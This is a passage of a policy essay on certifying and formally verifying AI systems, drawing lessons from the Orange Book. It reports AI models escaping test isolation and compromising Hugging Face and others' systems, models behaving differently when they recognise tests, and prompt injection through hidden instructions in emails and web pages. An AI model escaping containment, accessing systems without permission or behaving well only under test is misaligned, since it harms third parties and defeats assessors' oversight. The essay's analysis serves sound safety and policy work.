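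| Assessment | *T* in days | *T*/*R* if *R* is 86 days | *T*/*R* if *R* is 65 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 29 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| METR's work inside Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 78 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| METR's verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July, published 5 November | 113 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| C2 or B1 evaluation, as the NSA programme expected in 1998 | 365 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
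| Slowest EAL4 evaluation in the 2006 government figures | 760 | 8.8 | 11.7 |

METR can review a developer's written case before the next model appears, but a deeper assessment takes about as long as a release cycle. Evaluating a single version at the pace of Orange Book evaluations would be useless. METR's assessments were also simpler than certification in that nobody had to issue a pass or fail that a company might contest.

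Each day of delay also matters more when models improve faster. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, those models improve as much in 113 days as they used to in about seven months.

Assessors could start before release, as the NSA programme recommended for C2 and B1 products. OpenAI's plan to have assessors on site should make that easier. But developers keep training a model until shortly before release, and training in the final weeks can change its behaviour. Assessors who start early may therefore have to repeat their most important tests.

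AI can shorten assessments too. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. But METR's staff also held about fifteen interviews, and someone had to negotiate what METR could publish. If work like this takes up half of a 78-day assessment and AI does the other half ten times faster, the assessment would still take 43 days. If AI also halved the release interval, *T*/*R* would rise slightly.

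### Certifying the procedure instead of the model

A certificate could cover the developer's procedure for testing and releasing models, so that the certificate stays valid when a model changes. The NCSC tried something similar with its Ratings Maintenance Program. The AI Act also lets a company change a high-risk system without a new assessment if it described the planned changes in the original one.

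Anthropic has made a comparable argument. In a 2025 report, it concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that this conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope. A new model within that scope would then need only a short check.

It is hard to decide whether a new model is within the scope. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in unintended ways, much as a small change could disrupt a whole system at B2 and above.

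Developers can also misjudge when they have crossed a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A certified procedure would have depended on the judgement of whether that threshold had been crossed.

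Outsiders therefore need to check both a company's written procedure and the decisions it makes under that procedure. Written procedures are easier to compare than decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from other high-risk industries, which suggests that published criteria for AI developers' procedures are feasible. Certifying a procedure solves much of the delay problem if an assessor can quickly review the certification when a new model approaches a limit.

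Delays in evaluation also do less harm when the developer hosts the model than they did under the Orange Book. An agency using an old, rated operating system had to install each new version itself. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix a fault for every customer at once or withdraw the model. OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An assessor who finds a serious flaw after release can therefore still prevent much of the harm.

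This advantage disappears when people download a model's weights and run it themselves. Some customers of hosted systems also want limits on updates. A memorandum described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security requires approval before anyone modifies or disables an AI system that the US military depends on. The armed forces have good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off their software during an operation, but the same rule could delay an urgent safety fix.

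### Who would require a certificate

Unlike vendors of high-assurance systems, AI developers sell much the same model to everyone, so they can spread the cost of assessment across many customers. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Even a team ten times that size would cost a large developer little compared with its sales.

Waiting for an assessment could cost a developer far more than the assessment itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assessment costs $1 million and a new model earns an extra $100 million a month. A developer that holds the model back for two months loses $200 million in sales, 200 times the assessor's fee. It may also lose customers if its competitors do not wait. A company therefore has much more reason to accept an audit that runs alongside its releases than one that could delay them.

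The accord does not change this incentive. President Trump called it morally binding, but a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. The signatories did agree that legislation might eventually make sense. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to enact safety and security requirements and to support independent assessments. A developer that already does this work would benefit if the law made its rivals do the same, though smaller firms might struggle with the expense.

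Some laws already create demand for documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles severe risks covered by California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. But neither law requires developers to get an outside certificate before releasing a general-purpose model. A 2026 White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. If Congress passed it without adding federal duties, legal demand for documents would shrink.

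Business customers may create some demand for certification through ordinary purchasing. Many already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm assesses the supplier's security controls. Desai describes a new offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Assessors repeat AIUC-1's technical tests every quarter. A supplier that needs the report to win contracts will pay for it, as vendors paid for C2.

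Insurers could also create demand for certification. Suppose an insurer charges a company $100,000 a year to cover damage by its AI agents, but only $60,000 if the agents have a certificate that costs $25,000. The company saves $15,000 by getting the certificate. The insurer will offer the discount only if certified agents cause fewer claims, and it has little claims history from which to judge whether they do. Insurance is also a poor source of demand for protection against catastrophes, because the losses could be larger than any insurer could pay.

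Buyers and insurers are likely to support certificates for everyday risks to customers, such as leaked data or wrong refunds. But the people harmed by a large cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control may not be customers, so a buyer has little reason to pay extra to protect them, even if it fully understands the danger. Certification for these risks probably needs a law with penalties or a regulator that can stop a release.

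AI certification has one advantage over the Orange Book in creating demand, because some AI failures are visible. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

### What a model's certificate means for an agent

One of those incidents also shows how little a certificate for a model might cover. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber skills with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

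An assessor who tested the same models by asking them questions would have learned little about this risk, because it depended on the models' tools, which safeguards were switched off and how strongly the models were isolated. Windows NT's C2 rating similarly depended on how the machine was set up.

Long tasks add to the risk. Suppose a model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 steps, and each step is independent. A test of single answers will probably find nothing. But an agent that takes 500 steps has about a 5 percent chance of doing harm, and in a team of 20 such agents, the chance that at least one does harm is about 63 percent. Real steps are not independent, since an agent may build on its own bad decision, and agents can pass their mistakes to each other.

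Memory causes another problem, because an agent that stores notes from earlier work can behave differently next month even though the model has not changed. If the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions from an attacker, those instructions may end up in its notes. An assessor cannot test every state that the memory might reach.

A certificate can instead cover the whole agent, with a named set of tools, permissions and safeguards. AIUC-1 applies to agents, and the AI Act's conformity assessment applies to a complete high-risk system built on a model. This is closer to what the customer uses, but the certificate becomes outdated whenever the customer connects a new tool. Two certified agents can also be unsafe together, just as two approved computers could be in the cascading problem. If one agent can read confidential files and another can send e-mail, neither can leak the files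 alone, but the first might pass them to the second.

Certificates for released products would also miss events during development, such as the Hugging Face incident, which happened in an internal test. OpenAI's governance framework covers released models but only some risks from models the company uses internally. The White House accord is better in this respect because its controls apply during training as well as deployment.

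Platform change threatens AI certificates more directly than it threatened the Orange Book, because customers connect AI models to new tools every day, whereas the move away from shared machines took years. Certifying a general-purpose model can support a judgement about an agent built on it, but somebody still has to assess the agent where it is deployed.

### Scarce assessors and withheld evidence

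Government policy affects how many assessors there are, whether companies can rely on the rules staying the same, and how much buyers can learn from a report.

A modest number of assessors would be enough. If the six signatories each released four models a year, and each model needed 28 person-weeks of work, about 15 full-time people could do it. But METR, which is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, assessed only one subject, the speed of AI research. Assessors would also have to examine cyberattacks, biological weapons, sabotage and each company's safeguards, which might take 75 people or more. AI companies pay very high salaries for the skills these assessors need, and the NCSC struggled to keep its young engineers because their skills also commanded high salaries elsewhere.

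Changing rules make it risky to invest in compliance. PPC Land described the June 2026 order as reviving a safety review that President Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. The EU's delayed standards create similar uncertainty. A company that builds its procedures around one set of requirements may have to redo them if the requirements change, and an audit firm may hesitate to train staff for work that the next administration could stop requiring.

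National rivalry can also prevent assessors from examining a model. PPC Land cites a CNBC report that Anthropic told the European Commission it needed US government permission to share its Mythos model. If governments restrict access, European and American assessors cannot easily rely on shared tests. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems similarly separated countries that might have shared the cost of evaluation.

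Assessors who do get access may be unable to publish what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger METR was investigating. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

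Private access also let METR check whether the public version of a report was misleading. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

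Readers must still take much of METR's judgement on trust. Orange Book evaluators also saw confidential designs, but they judged them against public criteria and published a report on each product. For AI, a second assessor with access to the same private evidence could check the first assessor's work. This would protect the developer's secrets, but it would require more specialists, who are scarce.

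### Models that recognise a test

The Orange Book's evaluators worried about planted code that stayed inactive during testing. AI assessors face a similar problem even when nobody has planted anything, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed certification by behaving differently when they were tested. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn during training to distinguish tests from real work.

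In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some experiments. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI news, METR raised a related concern about Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had access to the unredacted report and other materials for that review, but that access does not by itself solve the problem.

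A rough calculation shows how much weaker a test can be when the model recognises it. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100 situations of a certain kind, and an assessor tries 300 of them. If the model cannot recognise tests, the assessor has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 26 percent. The assessor would then usually pass a model that will misbehave thousands of times in a million real situations of that kind.

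Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. Assessors can make tests more realistic by copying real tasks, study the model's internal workings, and monitor its behaviour after release. They can also assess the controls around the model, which should work even if the model misbehaves. None of these methods is complete, and the Hugging Face incident shows that the controls can fail too. But a certificate based on several kinds of evidence would be much stronger than one based only on the model's test answers.

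### Whether to certify AI anyway

The best argument for certification is that outside assessors have already found problems in developers' safety claims. In May 2026, METR concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The company had relied on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence. Few customers could have discovered this. Anthropic had invited the review, and companies that avoid outside review may have worse faults in their reports.

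A modest rule for AI, modeled on "C2 by '92", could make such scrutiny routine. It might require companies to give qualified assessors access, report incidents and respond to published findings. It would be cheap enough for large developers to accept, and regulators could tighten it as assessors learned more.

Critics can point to the same policy, since most vendors stopped at or near C2. A government that accepted a narrow AI audit might similarly stop asking for anything better, and the public might take the certificate as proof that the model was safe. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors could also favour those who ask easier questions. A weak certificate would then reduce the pressure for stronger rules, which would make it worse than having none.

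This danger depends largely on what the certificate claims. No current assessor has enough evidence to certify that a model is "safe". A narrower certificate could state that named assessors tested a particular version with particular tools, list the evidence they could not see, and expire after three months or when the developer releases a more capable model. Critics are right that companies will prefer the broader claim. A regulator could keep them from making it by setting the wording and choosing the assessors, but no US regulator has that power.

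## Which explanations threaten proofs of AI safety

Tests only sample a model's behaviour, so a model that recognises them can pass and misbehave later. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building AI systems that come with a proof of this kind, or something close to one. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense needs three things:

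- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines precisely what the system must or must not do;
- a *verifier*, which checks the system against the specification in the world model and produces a quantitative guarantee.

The guarantee can be a formal proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as one that holds only in the limit as computation grows. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it does not have to describe everything. Where feasible, it should overstate what could happen.

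An A1 design proof was similar on a smaller scale. Its specification came from the Bell–LaPadula model, and its model of the world contained only programs, files and labels.

### Networks, actions and ordinary software

Some proofs are about a neural network by itself. Researchers can sometimes show that no change to a photograph below a certain size will alter how a network labels it. Finding a useful property of a chatbot that fits this form is much harder. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds notes that a language model's probabilities for the next word lie between 0 and 1, but that bounds like this don't tell people what they want to know. People want to know whether the model will deceive them, and nobody has a formula for that. A proof about a network also no longer applies after the developer retrains it, which in 2026 happens every few months.

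Other proofs are about what an AI system does in a modelled world. Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot near the edge of a loading dock. In the world model, the robot moves one step away from the edge each second with probability 3/4 and one step closer with probability 1/4. Give each distance *d* the score *V*(*d*) = (1/3)^*d*, which is 1 at the edge and shrinks further away. A second later, the expected score is

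3/4 × (1/3)^(*d*+1) + 1/4 × (1/3)^(*d*−1) = (1/3)^*d*,

the same as before. If a score is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. A robot that starts six steps from the edge therefore has at most a (1/3)^6 chance, or 0.14 percent, of ever falling off.

The score is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that anyone can check without knowing how its author found it. Checking a certificate for a real controller takes much less computation than finding one, which may require an enormous search.

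The rest of an AI product is ordinary software, such as the operating system, the code that carries out the model's requests and the program that isolates the model. Proofs about this software do not depend on how the model works, so they remain valid when the developer replaces the model. The best-known example of software with such proofs is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4's proofs, completed the last of three proofs for 64-bit Arm processors (Proofcraft, 2026). Under a published list of assumptions, the three proofs show that the code meets its specification and that one program cannot change or obtain another's data without authorisation.

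### The programme that moved from AI to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple directed at first. In early 2024 the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a *gatekeeper*, which would verify what the AI proposed to do.

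In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, current director Nora Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building proof tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to protecting society from attacks, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally capable model without one.

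By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents. It still funds research on controllers in modelled worlds, so its move into cybersecurity does not show that the original idea was unworkable. But the idea depended on governments or companies requiring gatekeepers, so policy neglect threatens it, just as waivers undermined the Orange Book.

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

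Specialists in the 1980s verified two to six lines per working day, and the seL4 team worked no faster. The cybersecurity call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) puts the seL4 effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or roughly 1.6 lines per working day. Some of that time went into tools that later projects could reuse. Even extending the finished proofs to another type of processor was slow. Proofcraft announced the three Arm results in April 2024, April 2025 and August 2026.

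AI can now do much of this work. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny leaves many proof steps to an automatic solver, which partly explains the gap. These were ready-made models from 2025, and AI has improved greatly at mathematics since, so the figures are probably far too low for late 2026. However, the tasks were separate from each other, which makes them easier than verifying a whole operating system whose parts depend on each other.

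The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, shows how large a machine-checked proof can now be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years for about 100,000 lines of proof. At that rate, one person would need about 1,000 years to write 17 million lines. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI can write at great length. Within a week there was a version of only 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer.

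*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent program accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the day after its release. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof, and two of them had been proved never to accept a false one. The LOCK team had no such reassurance about its proof tool.

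Fast checking also removes much of the threat from slow evaluation, and it weakens Peter Neumann's objection that a complete code proof would soon be outdated. If AI can repair the proof after each change and a computer can recheck it overnight, the proof can keep up with the product. People need to repeat their review only when the specification or its assumptions change.

### Proving a theorem and specifying a program

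Nobody had to write a specification for the Riemann proof because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. The community then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

A new program has no such agreed statement. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, a developer might specify that every number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does in seconds. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Sorting is a simple task, and a developer specifying an operating system or a power grid has many more chances to leave out a requirement.

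In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its program correct in all cases. That is true when someone else writes the specification, but an AI that writes both the specification and the program may choose a specification that the program easily meets. The mathematicians at the System Development Corporation had a similar problem when they derived their specification from finished code.

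Ammann accepts that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specification and its assumptions, which people have to understand and check. AI proof search does not reduce the time this takes. One team in the ARIA programme interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry while modelling how medicines move through supply chains.

The budgets for ARIA's cybersecurity projects suggest that costs have shifted towards computing. Each team, typically two to four people, receives about £2.5–3.5 million and can expect to spend up to £200,000 on computing in every eight-week cycle. A 15-month project has about eight cycles, so computing could take £1.6 million, roughly half the budget. Mathematicians were the scarce resource on LOCK. These teams can buy much of their proof effort with computing, but they still need people who know what to prove.

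### An agent that may send email but must not cause harm

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to answer email, with a proof that it will do no harm. The developers put a gate, a small verified program, between the agent and the network. They can then try to write down the rules:

| Rule | Can they prove that the gate enforces it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every message passes through the gate | Yes, if the agent has no other route to the network | The agent does damage in another way, such as deleting files |
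| Each recipient is on an approved list, or the user has confirmed the message | Yes | The user confirms out of habit |
| The agent sends at most 20 messages an hour | Yes | One message is enough to do harm |
| Confidential data goes only to people allowed to see it | Partly, by restricting everything the agent writes after it reads a confidential file | Someone has labelled a file wrongly, or the gate blocks a harmless reply |
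| No message causes harm | No | The developers cannot define harm |

The second and third rules fit in one line. Let *A* be the approved list, *r*(*m*) the recipient of message *m*, *c*(*m*) the statement that the user confirmed it, and *n*(*m*) the number of messages sent in the hour up to and including *m*. For every message that leaves, the gate must ensure that

(*r*(*m*) ∈ *A* or *c*(*m*)) and *n*(*m*) ≤ 20.

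The specification also has to limit who can change *A*. If the agent can add addresses to the list, it can make any message satisfy the formula, and the rule will protect nobody. System Z similarly satisfied its definition of security without being secure.

Now suppose a criminal emails the agent a false invoice with hidden instructions. The agent forwards it to the company's accountant and asks her to pay it today. She is on the approved list, this is the only message that hour, and the invoice is not confidential, so every provable rule holds, but the company still loses the money. To exclude this case, the specification would have to cover whether the invoice is genuine and what the accountant will do when she reads it, and the gate has no access to either fact.

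The developers could use a second AI model to judge whether each message is harmful. They could prove that the gate blocks every message the second model labels harmful, but not that the labels are correct. If the second model catches all 3,000 harmful messages in a test, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 harmful messages of the same kind, but that estimate doesn't cover the other kinds an attacker will look for.

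The wrong-threat explanation therefore threatens proofs of AI safety more than cost does. An AI developer could repeat the mismatch between the Orange Book and the banks by proving limits on whom a system can message and how often, when the main danger is what the messages lead people to do.

### Whether the world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that a developer who proves a system safe in a world model still has to persuade everyone that the model matches the world closely enough. He thinks this moves the problem without solving it, and would rather people worked out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades. He is very sceptical that verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

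The warehouse robot shows how much a safety proof can depend on its model. Suppose the floor is slippery, and the robot really moves towards the edge with probability 2/5 instead of 1/4. Its chance of eventually falling off is then (2/3)^6, or 8.8 percent, 64 times the proven limit. The proof contains no mistake, so checking it again would not reveal the danger. Model errors can also enter in many other places. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

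One answer from proponents of guaranteed safe AI is to use a conservative model with a probabilistic bound. If the designers assume only that the chance of a step towards the edge is at most 2/5, the score (2/3)^*d* is a valid upper limit on the risk for any floor that meets this assumption. To keep the risk below 0.14 percent, they must start the robot 17 steps from the edge instead of six, so the guarantee is much more robust but requires nearly three times as much room.

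Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if the world stops matching the model. Over 100 seconds, the original model predicts about 25 steps towards the edge. A count of 40 would justify stopping the robot, since it is more than three standard deviations above the predicted average. This works for a slippery floor if the robot has not already fallen. It works less well against planted code or a deceptive model, which may behave normally until it does harm.

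Another answer is to build systems that people can verify, as a supporter of provable safety argues in a reply to Dickson's essay. For example, no method can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but a programmer can write a program that repeats a task exactly ten times and prove that it stops. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) similarly proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally, with a measured error between the simplified model and the detailed one. This is still a research agenda, though some of the parts exist.

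These answers work for a robot, whose designers can measure the floor and leave extra room, but they fail for the email agent. A conservative model of the accountant must assume that almost any message might lead her to make a bad payment, so the only safe agent in that model is one that sends nothing. A narrower specification avoids this problem, but then the proof no longer covers the harm that worried the company. The critics are therefore right to doubt broad promises that an AI will not harm people. Their case is much weaker against proofs about a machine with a few measurable ways to fail, or about software with one precisely defined job.

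### Containment, access control and network software

An experiment in December 2026 gave defenders a strong reason to want better software for such jobs. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier one, which an AI first beat in April, and the institute had not planted a way in.

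The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. That result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent under the same conditions. The rate against a defended network could be much lower, but a criminal can afford many attempts at about $50 each.

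The institute did not test whether verified software would have stopped the models. More direct evidence for verified software comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Expert attackers failed to defeat formally verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard. Ordinary testing, by contrast, can miss a flaw for decades. ARIA notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it.

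Where a defender puts verified software matters as much as how good it is. If a network has ten weak entry points and the defender secures nine, an AI can attack through the tenth. But if all traffic to a power station's control system has to pass through one device, proving that device correct protects the whole route. Dalrymple suggested using a formally verified firewall this way, on connections that used to run over dedicated wires and now cross the internet. Blacker and LOCK's mail guard also performed narrow functions between networks.

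The software that contains an AI agent is another good candidate for proof. Its specification can list the files, tools and network addresses that the agent may use, without defining good behaviour. The proof then holds even if the agent is deceptive and a better programmer than the people who built the container. Schell made the same argument for the security kernel, with planted code in place of the AI model. A verified container would have been relevant to the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face, though it would still have failed if someone had given the models a permission they should not have had.

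ARIA excludes social engineering, misconfiguration, supply-chain attacks, and physical side-channel attacks from its claims for verified software. It estimates that all other attacks account for 30–40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect code would not prevent most of that cost. The programme also plans for mistakes in its own specifications. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to produce and verify a component, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it.

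The market for isolation may be better than it was in 1990. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes how Google runs sensitive AI work on phones in a protected virtual machine, so that personal data should stay safe even if an attacker takes over the main operating system. Digital's VAX kernel also separated virtual machines, but customers would have had to buy it as a special product, whereas Google can include its version in the standard one. If proving such a component correct cost £3.5 million, the top of ARIA's range for a project, and 100 million phones used it, the proof would cost 3.5 pence per phone.
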